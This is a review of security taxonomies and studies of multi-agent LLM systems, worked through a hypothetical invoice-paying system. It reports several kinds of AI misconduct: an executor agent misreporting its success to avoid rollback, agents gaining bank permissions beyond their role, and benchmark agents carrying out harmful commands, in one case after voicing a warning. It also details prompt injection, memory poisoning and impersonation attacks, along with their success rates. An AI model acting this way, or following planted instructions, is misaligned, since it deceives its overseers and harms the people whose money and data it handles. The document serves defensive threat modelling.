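The basic unit of MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is the technique, a method an attacker uses. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's immediate aim. The Execution tactic, for instance, contains techniques for running malicious code. Some techniques divide into sub-techniques. ATLAS also contains countermeasures and case studies.

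Because MITRE's catalogue follows the attacker's aims, several entries may describe parts of a single attack. *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers a victim's agent calling a harmful tool. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers an attacker altering tools the agent already uses, including tools connected over MCP, to keep influencing the agent's actions. If the attacker then makes the agent delete files, *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* applies. OWASP would class much of this as tool misuse (T2) or supply chain compromise (T17), from which a team can learn what went wrong but not how far the attacker had got.

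MITRE added agent-related techniques to its ATLAS catalogue in stages. In autumn 2025, it adapted techniques from an attack matrix that Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, had built from its own research and other published work. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists additions such as stealing credentials from an agent's configuration, discovering which tools it has and sending data out through those tools. MITRE also renamed the older technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a vendor's guide that relies on MITRE's change log, counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in November 2025, up from 15 and 66 a month earlier.

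*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the project behind much of this growth. The project began in 2024, and by the April 2026 update it had helped add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 countermeasures and more than 20 case studies. Sixteen organisations contributed, including banks, security companies and Microsoft, so ATLAS and Microsoft's own taxonomy are not independent of each other. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and lets readers filter techniques by maturity, so a team can separate established attacks from emerging ones.

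ATLAS can also show how one step of an attack leads to the next. MITRE (2026) matched attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques, drew the sequence of each attack, and looked for the techniques attackers relied on most. Blocking one of these may stop several attacks.

The catalogue is weak for multi-agent systems because every tactic in it is an adversary's aim, which leaves out cases such as a verifier approving a wrong payment by mistake. The agent techniques described above also concern an agent's own tools and settings, and none of them needs a second agent. A team could trace a multi-agent attack as a series of these techniques, but would have to work out for itself why one agent accepted another's output.

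### Failures of cooperation

Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, concentrates on failures in governed multi-agent systems, meaning those under one organisation's control. Its failure modes include errors that cascade through the system, breakdowns in communication between agents, and monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models share a weakness and fail together. It relates these failures to four typical designs:

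- a group of agents that is equivalent to a single agent;
- a central orchestrator with specialised delegates;
- a swarm that solves problems together;
- a distributed task force.

The invoice system resembles the design with an orchestrator. If its reader and verifier ran on the same model, both might misread an ambiguous invoice in the same way, and the verifier's approval would add little assurance.

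The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) starts from the agents' interests. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate in a way that harms others. All three categories require several agents, and they also apply across systems with different owners. If the suppliers in the running example used pricing agents that learned to keep prices high together, that would be collusion, even though the invoice system would be working correctly. Inside the invoice system, miscoordination is the more obvious risk. The planner might assume that the reader had confirmed a bank account, while the reader assumed that the verifier would do it.

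These categories describe how cooperation fails, but a security team also needs to know the route by which an attack reaches its target.

### Following an attack from agent to agent

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review common in security research), Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 197 works on the security of multi-agent LLM systems. Their unit of analysis is a complete attack path, which runs from the attacker's position, across one or more interfaces between participants, to one of seven families of system-level failure. They call each separately addressable participant a principal. Several principals may run on the same model, but a planner and a verifier that are only steps inside one principal do not make a multi-agent system. The four agents in the invoice system qualify because they send each other messages and delegate work.

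An attacker may control content or services outside the system, act as an authorised user, control one of the agents, or control shared infrastructure such as the router or the memory store. The attack then crosses some of six interfaces:

| Interface | What happens there | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Users, agents or data enter the system. | The hostile invoice reaches the reader. |
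| Message transfer | Information passes between agents. | The reader sends on the false account number. |
| State propagation | Stored information affects a later step or another agent. | The number enters the supplier memory. |
| Authority transfer and action | An agent delegates or uses a privilege. | The payer sends the money. |
| Collective commitment | Separate outputs become a joint decision. | The verifier's approval completes the decision to pay. |
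| Detection and intervention | The system monitors, blocks or repairs. | A person reviews payments above $10,000. |

Eight conditions affect how far an attack travels, including which agents can communicate, where the system keeps its memory, who can join, and which agents hold privileges. For instance, an attack on the reader agent would be more dangerous if that agent could also use the bank tool. In the hostile invoice example, a team can see each boundary crossing where the system could have checked the account number.

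Yang and colleagues also ask whether a failure really depends on several agents. They distinguish four cases:

- An inherited failure stays much the same when researchers remove the interaction between agents.
- An amplified failure can happen without the interaction, but the interaction makes it more likely, more lasting or more damaging.
- A composition-induced failure appears only when agents or steps combine, as when harmless fragments of a prompt become harmful together.
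- A structurally multi-agent failure, such as collusion, makes no sense without several agents.

The hostile invoice is a doubtful example of a multi-agent threat. A single agent that read the invoice, checked the purchase order and made the payment would probably pay the wrong account too, since the purchase order contains no account number. The loss would then be largely inherited. It would count as amplified if the paying agent trusted the account number more when it came from the reading agent than it would have trusted the invoice itself.

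The comparison is hard to control because replacing four agents with one also changes which agent holds the bank permission and how the system stores information, and either change might explain a difference in the result. Yang and colleagues recommend changing one condition at a time where possible, and otherwise reporting what else changed. They also point out that interaction does not always make a system less secure.

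The works came from searching major security and AI venues and following citations. The main findings rest on 115 works that had passed peer review or had at least ten citations. The other 82 are used more selectively, as signs of where the field is going. The resulting framework maps what researchers have studied and does not show how often each path occurs in practice.

### Adding time to the layers

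Some researchers still divided a system into parts but changed the divisions. Narajala and Narayan's 2025 framework, ATFAA, groups nine threats into five domains: the agent's reasoning, persistence over time, execution of actions, trust boundaries, and evasion of governance. None of these domains is specific to multi-agent systems. The persistence domain also overlaps with others, because an attack on an agent's reasoning or permissions can last for months.

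*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) avoids the overlap by making time a separate dimension. Its Layered Attack Surface Model has seven layers: the foundation model, the agent's reasoning, memory, tool execution, multi-agent coordination, the wider ecosystem, and governance. Coordination between agents has its own layer, whereas MAESTRO's top layer combines agents with users, applications and marketplaces.

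Attacks also fall into four time classes. T1 attacks take effect within a single call to the model, T2 attacks within one session, and T3 attacks across sessions. T4 covers attacks hidden in the model's weights or training data, as well as harm with no distinct hostile input. In the invoice example, the first false payment is T2, while next month's payment to the account number in memory is T3. A reviewer working layer by layer could list memory poisoning without noticing that the second payment needs a different check. These labels are easy to confuse with those in OWASP's list, where T1 means memory poisoning.

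Chu placed 116 papers on a grid of the seven layers and four time classes. Some papers belong in more than one cell, so the grid contains 144 placements. Only nine of these (6.3%) are in the six cells that combine the three upper layers with the two slowest time classes, where Chu considers the threats most severe. Seven of the 28 cells have no published defence, although researchers have documented attacks in three of them. None of the benchmarks he surveyed tests the two slowest classes.

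He coded every paper himself, with no second person checking the placements, and does not claim that any cell's count is accurate to better than one paper. Still, the gap in published research is probably real, because he included 26 recent papers specifically for addressing thinly covered areas and those areas remained thin. His search left out most conference demonstrations, vendor advisories and red-team reports, so industry may have found attacks or built defences in cells that look empty.

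Chu also offers a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack localised at another. The hostile invoice is not localised in this sense, because it passes through the agents' reasoning, their memory, their messages and the bank tool, so the theorem does not rule out catching it at any of those points. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on one kind of filter, but it is less useful for predicting where a particular attack will be visible.

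Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, found a similar imbalance with a different method. They reviewed 66 studies and labelled each threat by the part of the system affected, the boundary involved, the security property lost and the design in which researchers had tested it. These labels don't record the order of events, as Yang and colleagues' paths do, but they distinguish threats that researchers have tested from those they have only described. Among the 22 studies that tested attacks and published code, data or other materials, most of the evidence came from single-agent systems. Baek and colleagues limit this finding to the studies they selected, which excluded any without published materials. Teams building multi-agent systems can therefore expect a guide's entries on interaction to be less tested than its entries on prompts, memory and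 tools.

### Seventeen proposed additions to OWASP's guide

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt proposed 17 classes of threat for OWASP's multi-agent guide, and judged that the guide missed ten of them and only partly covered the other seven. They drew the classes from research based on what is mathematically or physically possible rather than on observed incidents.

Each verdict has a label, a short statement of what the guide leaves out, and a reason the omission matters when several agents work together. For four of the seven partly covered classes, the label also names the closest existing threats. A second table describes each class, explains how it arises and gives an example. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt give no rule for deciding when a threat counts as covered, and they do not report that anyone else repeated the classification. They also included only classes they wanted to add, so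 ten out of seventeen is not an estimate of the share of multi-agent threats that OWASP missed.

Some of Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's verdicts on the OWASP guide are open to dispute. They say that OWASP treats hallucinations as isolated events, and they give tool misuse and memory poisoning as the nearest threats. But the guide applies OWASP's main list, where T5 already covers hallucinations that spread. They also say that the guide does not cover agents gaining powers through inherited permissions, although T3 includes inherited roles. This disagreement may be about scope, since T3 assumes an attacker, while in their example a verifier starts carrying out tasks because of permissions it inherited, with no attacker involved.

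The total also depends on how finely they divided the classes. For example, they list agents that satisfy a score without doing the task separately from flawed measures that reward bad work, but another reviewer might have combined the two. A single agent can also satisfy a score without doing the task, so this threat might be inherited rather than specific to multi-agent systems under Yang and colleagues' test. The ten missing classes are best read as two specialists' suggestions for what OWASP should consider.

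Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also suggest ways to test a system against such threats. A team can delay or corrupt messages, or plant false information in one agent and measure how far it spreads. For instance, a tester could change the account number in the reader's message, and the invoice system would still pay.

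## Trust between agents: identity, messages and delegated authority

A digital signature would expose the tester's change to the account number in the reader's message. The sender computes the signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key. If anyone changes the message on the way, the check fails. A signature would not stop the hostile invoice, because in that case the reader itself sends the false number with a valid signature.

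### Three questions about a message

An agent that receives a message needs to check whether the sender is who it claims to be, whether the message is unaltered, and whether to act on it even if both are true. A signature lets the agent check the first two. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the message and, in the forms most software uses, also reveals tampering. Neither is enough to decide whether to act on the message. A valid signature shows that the word "approved" came from the verifier, but not that the verifier checked the right invoice, had good records or was entitled to approve the sum.

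The first two answers also have limits. An attacker who steals the verifier's key can sign as the verifier. An attacker can also resend an old but genuine approval, so *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) recommends signatures that include the time.

According to Chu, agents lower in a hierarchy typically carry out instructions from the agent above without checking them independently. In the attacks he describes, one compromised agent includes hostile instructions in its ordinary output, and the agents that read it pass them on. The attacker needs no access to the channels between agents, and every message signature would still be valid.

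Information can also be lost between messages. Yang and colleagues point out that a whole run can be unsafe even when each exchange is valid, because a summary or handover dropped the origin, purpose or authority needed for a later decision. In the invoice system, the reader's message may include the account number but not that it came from the supplier's notes field. The payer then cannot distinguish it from a number in the company's own records.

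### How the guides divide the problem

OWASP's T9, identity spoofing, mainly concerns the first question. In one of its scenarios, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage. The attacker can then call the company's services directly, bypassing the safeguards in the agent's conversations, until someone revokes or replaces the token. OWASP suggests using a second model to detect agents that behave out of character. But in another T9 scenario, a hostile agent copies a legitimate agent's style and decisions, which this method would be least likely to detect.

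T12, communication poisoning, covers altered messages and false content, so it combines the second question with part of the third. An attacker might intercept a message, delay it, or falsely report that the other agents have agreed. T14, human attacks on multi-agent systems, is closest to the third question because it covers people who exploit delegation and trust between agents. T14 also includes flooding agents with urgent tasks, which is a denial-of-service attack and needs a different defence.

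The Top 10 for Agentic Applications largely leaves out the third question. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI03 as agents reusing, escalating or leaking inherited access, and ASI07 as messages without authentication or protection. An authenticated message that the receiver should not follow fits neither description well. T14 would cover it, but is one of the four threats with no counterpart among the ten titles.

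Microsoft separates agent compromise from agent impersonation, whereas OWASP's T9 combines them. The distinction is useful because a register of permitted agents would stop an unregistered agent using another agent's name, but not a registered agent that has been compromised.

In Microsoft's flow manipulation example, a genuine, unaltered message contains the stop word that ends the work early. OWASP's nearest equivalent is an example under T16 (protocol abuse), in which malformed messages imitate a protocol step or skip a consent request.

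MAESTRO's placement of impersonation has changed over time. Huang's original list puts it in layer 7, the agent ecosystem. In the A2A analysis, Huang and Habler put it in layer 3, agent frameworks, and put stolen credentials in layer 6, security and compliance. The 2026 draft puts identity in its cross-cutting layers. A team that assigns each layer to a different group should therefore name one owner for agent identity.

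T8, untraceability, matters once something has gone wrong. OWASP recommends cryptographically signed logs that nobody can alter. All four agents in the invoice system write to the shared log, so signed entries would let an investigator distinguish the verifier's own record of an approval from the payer's claim that there was one. But signing each entry separately does not reveal deletions. In OWASP's example of an automated expense system, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a logging agent remove fraudulent transactions. The log would also need a protected sequence, so that missing entries are visible.

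### Whose authority an agent uses

Each delegated payment in the invoice system involves four steps.

1. The company authorises the system to pay suppliers, with a person approving any payment above $10,000.
2. The planner assigns one payment to the payer. The assignment is an instruction, and it may or may not carry a permission.
3. The payer calls the bank tool with a credential. This could be the payer's own machine account, the login session of the employee who started the run, or a token that the planner passed on.
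4. The bank checks the credential. It does not see the messages that led to the payment.

The choice in step 3 determines what an attacker can gain. If the payer uses its own account, anyone who can influence it benefits from its rights, making it a possible confused deputy. If it uses an employee's session, it may inherit permissions unrelated to invoices. OWASP warns that agents can gain excessive rights in this way from user sessions and service tokens. A token from the planner is safer only if it grants less access than the planner has.

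Yang and colleagues judge an action by whether it stays within the authority, purpose, resource and scope originally allowed. In the invoice system, a suitable token would permit one payment of a stated amount to a stated account and expire within minutes. For ASI03, the security vendor Aikido's blog post *owasp top 10 agentic applications* similarly recommends short-lived credentials, permissions limited to the task, a separate identity for each agent, and an authorisation check on every action. OWASP would also forbid agents from delegating privileges to each other except through workflows the organisation has defined in advance.

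Expiry matters because temporary rights can become permanent. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker persuades an agent to take on administrator rights for troubleshooting, then uses a configuration error to keep them.

Rights can also spread with no attacker involved. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt call this unsafe delegation escalation, and trace it to badly configured roles and permissions that agents inherit implicitly. For example, a developer who wants the verifier to read draft payments might add it to the payer's permission group. If that group also has access to the bank tool, the verifier can now send money. When it finds a wrong amount, it may correct and send the payment instead of rejecting it. The company no longer separates making payments from checking them, although each change to the settings looked reasonable.

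A chain of agents can have a similar effect without changing any settings. In OWASP's delegation loop, an attacker keeps passing a request between interdependent agents until the system grants higher access on the assumption that an earlier agent validated the request. OWASP's monitoring measures include looking for actions that one agent denied and another later approved. This would catch a loop that began with a refusal, but not one in which every agent assumed that another had checked the request.

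### Pressure, persuasion and misreporting

Three more of the classes that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt propose concern genuine messages from agents in their proper roles.

Delegation pressure occurs when a higher-level agent overrides one below it. For example, the invoice system's planner might tell the payer to proceed even though the verifier objected. If the payer treats the planner as the final authority, the verifier's objection won't stop the payment.

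In affective prompt framing, the style of one agent's message influences another agent's decision. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt give the example of an executor whose confident language leads a verifier to approve faulty output. They also include imitated authority, emotional tone and hypothetical scenarios in this category. When the agents handle a payment, a partial defence is to give the verifier only the amount, supplier and account number, so that it never reads the executor's argument for paying.

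The third class is misreporting by a legitimate agent. For example, an executor overstates its success so that the verifier won't undo its work, because a rollback would lower the executor's performance score. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt say OWASP's guide only partly covers this because it deals with deception by compromised or impersonated agents. Their assessment is fair, because although OWASP's T7 includes deception without an attacker, none of its five main scenarios has one agent deceive another.

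A blog post by the software company SAS recommends showing such influence on the diagram by marking every point where agents exchange goals, much as a modeller marks trust boundaries. It also recommends validating the goals exchanged there. In its example, a coding assistant drifts towards writing only video games and persuades a calendar assistant to schedule gaming sessions. Neither agent is malicious, and authentication would not help. The developer could check the goals that the agents exchange or prevent the exchange.

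### A threat model of the A2A protocol

Huang and Habler applied MAESTRO to A2A in April 2025, the month Google released the protocol. They assigned its parts to the seven layers, placing the protocol and the agents' cards in layer 3. They described 14 threats and added two examples of cross-layer attacks. Seven of the threats directly concern trust between agents. The first digit of each threat's label is its MAESTRO layer, so T3.1 is unrelated to OWASP's T3.

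| Threat | What happens | Risk | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3.1 Agent impersonation | An attacker poses as a legitimate agent with a false card or stolen credentials. | High | Verifiable identifiers; strong authentication; a trusted register of agents |
| T3.2 Message injection | An attacker puts hostile content into a message or its metadata. | High | Digital signatures; input checks; content filters |
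| T3.3 Protocol downgrade | An attacker forces agents to use an older, weaker version. | Medium | Secure version negotiation; a policy for retiring old versions |
| T3.4 False server | A server poses as one that a trusted company runs. | High | Signed cards; a public log of cards; mutual authentication |
| T6.1 Stolen credentials | An attacker obtains an agent's keys and acts as that agent. | High | Secure key storage; regular replacement of keys |
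| T6.3 Abuse of delegated authority | An agent exceeds the permissions it received. | Not rated | User consent; detailed auditing; strict token checks |
| T7.1 Malicious agent interaction | A compromised agent harms the agents it works with. | High | Secure communication; reputation systems; isolation |

Huang and Habler list ten controls for a false server but only three for abuse of delegated authority, which they describe in one sentence, with no attack route or rating. A reader would be well prepared for the first two questions about a message but not for the third.

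Some of the controls can also fail in a case that Huang and Habler describe, where an attacker takes over a legitimate but less important server and uses it to pose as a trusted company. If the server belongs to that company, its certificate and domain are genuine, so mutual authentication succeeds. Only monitoring the server's behaviour or limiting what other agents will do at its request could then contain the attack.

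Version 1.0 of A2A followed in March 2026, so teams should check the 2025 list against the version they run. Protocol changes can address false cards and downgrades, for example by supporting signed cards and stricter version negotiation. But a signed card only helps if the calling agent's software verifies the signature. No version of the protocol can prevent a company from leaking its keys or determine that a well-formed request from a compromised partner is harmful.

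### Evidence on how readily agents comply

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested how often attacks on multi-agent systems succeed. They built a team of four agents for each of five fields (education, law, finance, healthcare and news). They wrote 300 attack cases, ten for each of six attacks in each field, and added 100 harmless tasks. Ten language models ran the cases, most of them in three arrangements of the AutoGen agent framework and two of CrewAI, another framework. The tools were simulated. A language model judged the results, with a check on whether the agents had called the harmful tool.

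The impersonation attack succeeded in an average of 82% of cases across the ten models when AutoGen agents handed control to one another. With a central orchestrator, an arrangement closer to the invoice system, the published results average 78%, and no model refused any of these requests outright. Kavathekar and colleagues describe one case in which an agent warned that erasing every quiz record might be harmful, then erased them anyway.

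Kavathekar and colleagues use "impersonation" to mean a sentence in the user's request claiming that the request comes from an administrator or another authority. No agent forges another's identity, so the attack is closer to the imitated authority in Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's persuasive framing than to the stolen or forged credentials in OWASP's T9. Signing the messages between agents would not have stopped it, but a program that checked the user's actual role could have.

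Kavathekar and colleagues attribute the high rate to agents giving priority to perceived authorities, but their data support this only weakly. Direct prompt injection, which adds a hostile instruction to the user's request without claiming authority, averaged 82% with the central orchestrator and 79% when the agents took fixed turns. Impersonation averaged 78% and 80% in the same arrangements. The gap was large only in the handover arrangement, at 82% against 68%. The two attacks also used different cases, so the benchmark cannot isolate the effect of the claimed authority.

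Attacks from inside the team worked less often. A single compromised agent that produced false or disruptive output succeeded in 44% to 47% of cases on average, depending on the AutoGen arrangement. Colluding agents succeeded in 3% to 13% on average. Kavathekar and colleagues note that one colluding agent often completed its part while the other failed, which lowered the score.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested requests from one agent to another more directly. The researchers kept the agent's structure and its handling of users and outside sources the same to isolate trust between agents. Every model they tested ran a hostile command when another agent asked for it. The attack needed no jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards). The study attributes the result to agents' trust in each other and the receiving agent's access to a tool for running commands.

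A rate of 100% shows that the safeguards failed for that kind of command, but not how often models would comply with other requests. To show that a model obeys an agent where it would refuse a person, researchers need to send it the same request, worded identically, from both. TAMAS does not include such a pair. Both studies date from 2025, so newer models may respond differently. A team should therefore run the paired test on its own system before relying on a model to refuse.

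### A message reading "verifier approved"

Suppose the payer receives a message about the $8,000 invoice that reads "verifier approved". An outsider may have forged it, or someone may have altered a rejection in transit. The planner may have written it to overrule the verifier. The reader may have copied the words from the invoice, in which case the reader's signature is valid even though the verifier never approved anything. Or the verifier may have sent it after a real check. How the message should be classified depends on which of these happened.

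| Guide | If someone forged or altered the message | If a legitimate agent sent it | Recommended control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's longer list | T9 for a false identity; T12 for a false or altered message | T14 if a person exploited trust between agents | Mutual authentication; message authentication; several approvals for critical decisions |
| OWASP's Top 10 | ASI07; ASI03 if the attacker used a stolen credential | ASI01 if hidden instructions caused it; otherwise no clear entry | For ASI03, short-lived credentials and authorisation of every action, according to Aikido |
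| MAESTRO, as applied to A2A | T3.1 or T3.2; T6.1 for a stolen key | T7.1 if the sender is compromised | Signatures, if necessary from several trusted agents; isolation of agents |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Agent impersonation | Inter-agent trust escalation if a compromised agent claims extra permission; flow manipulation if the phrase itself triggers payment | A check of the claimed identity and permissions, which the trust escalation entry describes as missing |
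| Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt | No separate class | Delegation pressure, persuasive framing or misreporting | Tests that corrupt messages or plant false information |

OWASP's closest scenario, in which a hostile agent poses as a financial approval agent, appears under yet another number, T13 (rogue agents). An honest but mistaken approval fits poorly in both the Top 10 and the A2A model, since neither has an entry for a legitimate agent that is wrong about whether to pay.

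The company could handle most of these cases by having the verifier issue a signed, single-use record as the approval, instead of relying on the phrase. The record would name the invoice, the supplier, the amount and the account. An ordinary program in front of the bank tool would check the record and ignore any claim of approval in a message. This check would block forged messages, old approvals, copied text and an overruling planner. OWASP also recommends explicit user approval for any tool call with a financial function, but the invoice system does not require it below $10,000.

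None of this helps if the verifier really approved the hostile invoice. Its record would be genuine but would contain the attacker's account number, which the verifier could not check because the purchase order has no account number. A second approving agent would add nothing if it read the same purchase order. The verifier needs the supplier's account number from a source that neither the invoice nor the other agents can change.

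## Shared context and memory

The invoice system's long-term memory is an unsafe source for the account number the verifier needs. It already holds each supplier's usual account, but all four agents can write to it, including the reader, whose input comes from outside the company. An attacker who gets a false number into the memory can defeat any check that relies on it.

### How a supplier's note becomes company data

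Suppose an attacker with access to a supplier's mailbox adds a note to its March invoice, saying its bank details will change in April. The system pays the March invoice into the old account, so nobody loses money and no check fails. In April the supplier sends a genuine invoice for $8,000. Between the two payments, the new account number goes through five steps and loses part of its history.

1. The reader receives the March invoice. The system still has the whole document, so anyone who looked could see that the new number appears only in a free-text note and differs from the account printed on the invoice.
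2. The reader sends the planner a summary with the supplier, the amount and the new account. The summary omits where the number appeared and that nobody has confirmed it.
3. The reader saves the number in long-term memory as the supplier's usual account. The entry names neither the invoice nor the agent that wrote it. It also overwrites the old number, which removes the evidence of a conflict.
4. In April the payer looks up the supplier and finds the new number. The March session is over, and the payer cannot distinguish this entry from one that an employee typed in.
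5. The verifier compares the payment with the memory and finds a match. It takes the match as confirmation, although both numbers come from the same note.

The April invoice still shows the supplier's real account. After the earlier fraud, the company may have told its agents to use the stored number whenever an invoice shows a different one, and under that rule they now send the money to the attacker. A human approving a larger payment would miss the fraud too, because the agents' summary would accurately show that the account matches the company's records.

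Yang and colleagues call the third and fourth steps state propagation, which can bring an attacker's influence back after the original exchange has ended. How a system stores its state also determines whether anyone can later trace, revoke or repair what came from a bad entry. Bryan and colleagues list loss of data provenance (the record of where data came from) as a separate security failure. Neither of OWASP's lists has an entry with that title. The closest, T8, concerns tracing what an agent did rather than where its facts came from.

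### Input, store or goal

The March note starts as a hostile input, then becomes a corrupted record, and might also change an agent's goal. Each guide focuses on a different part of this sequence.

| Entry | Part of the invoice case it fits | Is the one-month delay visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: cross-domain prompt injection | The note as the reader receives it | Only in an example where a hostile document stays in a store |
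| Microsoft: memory poisoning | The stored account number | Yes, the content takes effect each time the agent recalls it |
| Microsoft: session context contamination | None, because April is a new session | Only delays within one session |
| OWASP: T1 memory poisoning | The stored account number | Yes, it includes false information carried across sessions |
| OWASP: T6 goal manipulation | The reader's decision to change the supplier's details | Partly, through an example of gradual change to a plan |
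| OWASP: ASI01 agent goal hijack | The reader's decision to change the supplier's details | No |
| OWASP: ASI06 memory and context poisoning | The stored account number | Yes, it includes effects across sessions or agents |
| MAESTRO: data operations layer | The supplier memory and the contents of messages | No, the layer gives a place but not a time |
| Chu: memory layer, cross-session class | The March entry and the April payment together | Yes, by definition |

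The judgements on ASI01 and ASI06 are based on short summaries from TechRepublic and from the *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* by Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor.

The entries differ because the guides use different criteria. OWASP classifies the note by its effect, as T1 or T6, while Bryan and colleagues record both the entry route and the corrupted memory. MAESTRO sorts threats by layer. Huang and Habler's data operations layer includes both the data in agents' messages and the stores that agents search, so a number can move from a message into permanent memory without leaving the layer. A team that looks only for movement between layers would miss the step that makes the attack last.

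Whether T6 applies in April depends on what the attacker stored. The payer's task is still to pay the supplier, and only its information is wrong. If the attacker had stored an instruction to send a copy of every payment to an outside address, that would have changed the agent's task as well as its memory, and both T6 and ASI01 would apply. A filter that looks for commands might catch that instruction, but a false account number looks like any other.

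T6 also assumes an attacker, but Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt point out that a goal can drift without one. For instance, a subplanner may alter the strategy, and the executor may then complete an action that no longer serves the original goal. They rate OWASP's coverage of this drift as partial.

The guides also treat document stores differently. OWASP largely leaves attacks on them to its older LLM list, so a team working from T1 alone would need a second list to cover tampering with the purchase orders. Bryan and colleagues give these attacks a separate entry. In their example, an employee adds praise for himself to the feedback that an agent uses for performance reviews. ASI06 covers document stores and memory together.

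An attacker can also influence what an agent retrieves from a store that contains nothing false. The playbook based on OWASP's multi-agent guide calls this retrieval manipulation, and its MAESTRO mapping places it in the data operations layer. In the expense-claim example from *Case Studies*, an employee words a claim to resemble an approved category, and the search returns a permissive passage of the policy. Controls on who can write to the store would not stop this, because the attacker changes only the query.

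MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, also part of the playbook, adds an attack that it says neither T1 nor T12 covers. An agent receives a message from another agent over A2A, stores it in its working memory and continues to treat it as true. The taxonomy slightly overstates the gap, because in one of OWASP's T1 scenarios an attacker puts a false refund policy into shared memory and other customer-service agents apply it. But that scenario does not specify how the policy got there, and the playbook's entry identifies messages as one route.

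Chu explains that the delay matters because the March entry looks like a normal write and the April lookup looks like a normal read, so neither session contains evidence of the whole attack. Of the guides in the table, only Chu's requires the analyst to fill in a category for time. Teams using the other guides can find the delay in the wording of an entry, but they have to think to ask how long each item will stay in memory. Microsoft notes that MITRE's catalogue also includes memory poisoning as a technique.

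The delay can also come before the memory is changed. In a hypothetical case in Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), an assistant opens a shared document containing hidden instructions but doesn't act on them. Days later, an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant changes its memory so that the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule. Someone auditing the first session would find no change to the memory. Microsoft based the case on vulnerability reports from three researchers.

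### Poisoned, stale, confused or distorted

When the stored account number differs from the one on an invoice, poisoning is only one possible explanation.

The entry may simply be out of date. If a supplier changes banks and nobody updates the memory, the system pays into a closed account. Here, as in the April fraud, the invoice is right and the memory is wrong. With the hostile invoice from the earlier sections, the invoice was wrong. No fixed rule about which source to prefer works in all three cases, so the company has to confirm the account number some other way.

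The MAESTRO playbook's entry for stale data is "semantic drift". Its glossary also has a related term, "embedding drift", which can cover both stale and poisoned data. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so that software can search for similar ones. According to the glossary, embeddings can drift because of an update to the software that produces them, a change in the documents, or deliberate manipulation. An engineer who finds "embedding drift" in an incident report therefore can't tell from the term alone whether to rebuild the index or look for an intruder.

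Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt add two problems that can occur without an attacker or an outdated entry. One is context confusion, in which an agent mixes up messages from several agents with different roles. Their example is a verifier that must keep different agents' conversations apart on a message board, and they attribute the failure to language models' weakness at handling different levels of context. In the invoice system, the shared log might contain the planner's instruction to use a new account once someone has confirmed it, followed by the reader's note that it has recorded the new account. A verifier that combined the two entries could conclude that someone had confirmed the account number, although both entries would be accurate and could carry valid signatures.

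In context distortion, a safety measure removes something the receiving agent needed. Suppose the supplier really is changing banks and tells the company not to use the new account until they have spoken by phone. A filter that deletes commands from outside text to defend against prompt injection might delete that sentence and leave the account number. Operators may also paraphrase agents' messages to break up hidden signals between the agents, and the paraphrase can lose a condition or an exception.

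Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt judge that OWASP's multi-agent guide covers neither problem. OWASP's main list seems to omit them too, because T1 and T12 both begin with an attacker. A team that recorded either problem as memory poisoning would probably respond with stricter filtering, which would not help a confused verifier and could make distortion worse.

### What the tests measured

Bryan and colleagues tested memory poisoning on an email assistant built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The assistant kept separate memories for procedures, past events and facts, and chose what to save and when to look it up. It could answer an incoming email, ignore it or notify the user. The attacker first emailed an instruction to forward messages about the company's internal code to an outside address. Thirty test emails followed, ten for each of the three actions, and the ten that called for an answer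 all concerned internal code.

The attack succeeded in four of those ten cases. In the other six, the assistant answered without checking its memory. The testers then changed its standing instructions to encourage it to consult its memory before answering, and the success rate rose to over 80%. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so its everyday work would have given the user no warning. When the attacker's instruction was bluntly worded, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its reply, which made the attack easy to spot, but more careful wording hid it much better.

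Four successes in ten emails give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. The increase is more informative than either success rate because the testers could see what caused it. The assistant had been partly protected because it made little use of its memory, and the change that made the memory more useful also made the attack more reliable. However, the experiment tested an assistant reading its own memory, so it does not show how a second agent would treat the same entry.

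Later evidence suggests that the problem persisted beyond that model. Microsoft frequently observed memory poisoning in the red-team work behind its 2026 taxonomy, often combined with indirect prompt injection. A single successful injection was enough because the agent itself carried the planted text into later sessions. Data planted early in a session was also highly effective. Detection would have required analysing behaviour over a whole session, which most of the systems could not do.

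Chu reports a 2025 attack called MINJA, in which the attacker can affect the agent's memory only by sending queries. The attack placed false records in memory in 98.2% of attempts, though the share that went on to cause harm may be lower. The result still suggests that restricting direct access to the database is a weak defence when the agent writes to memory based on what users tell it.

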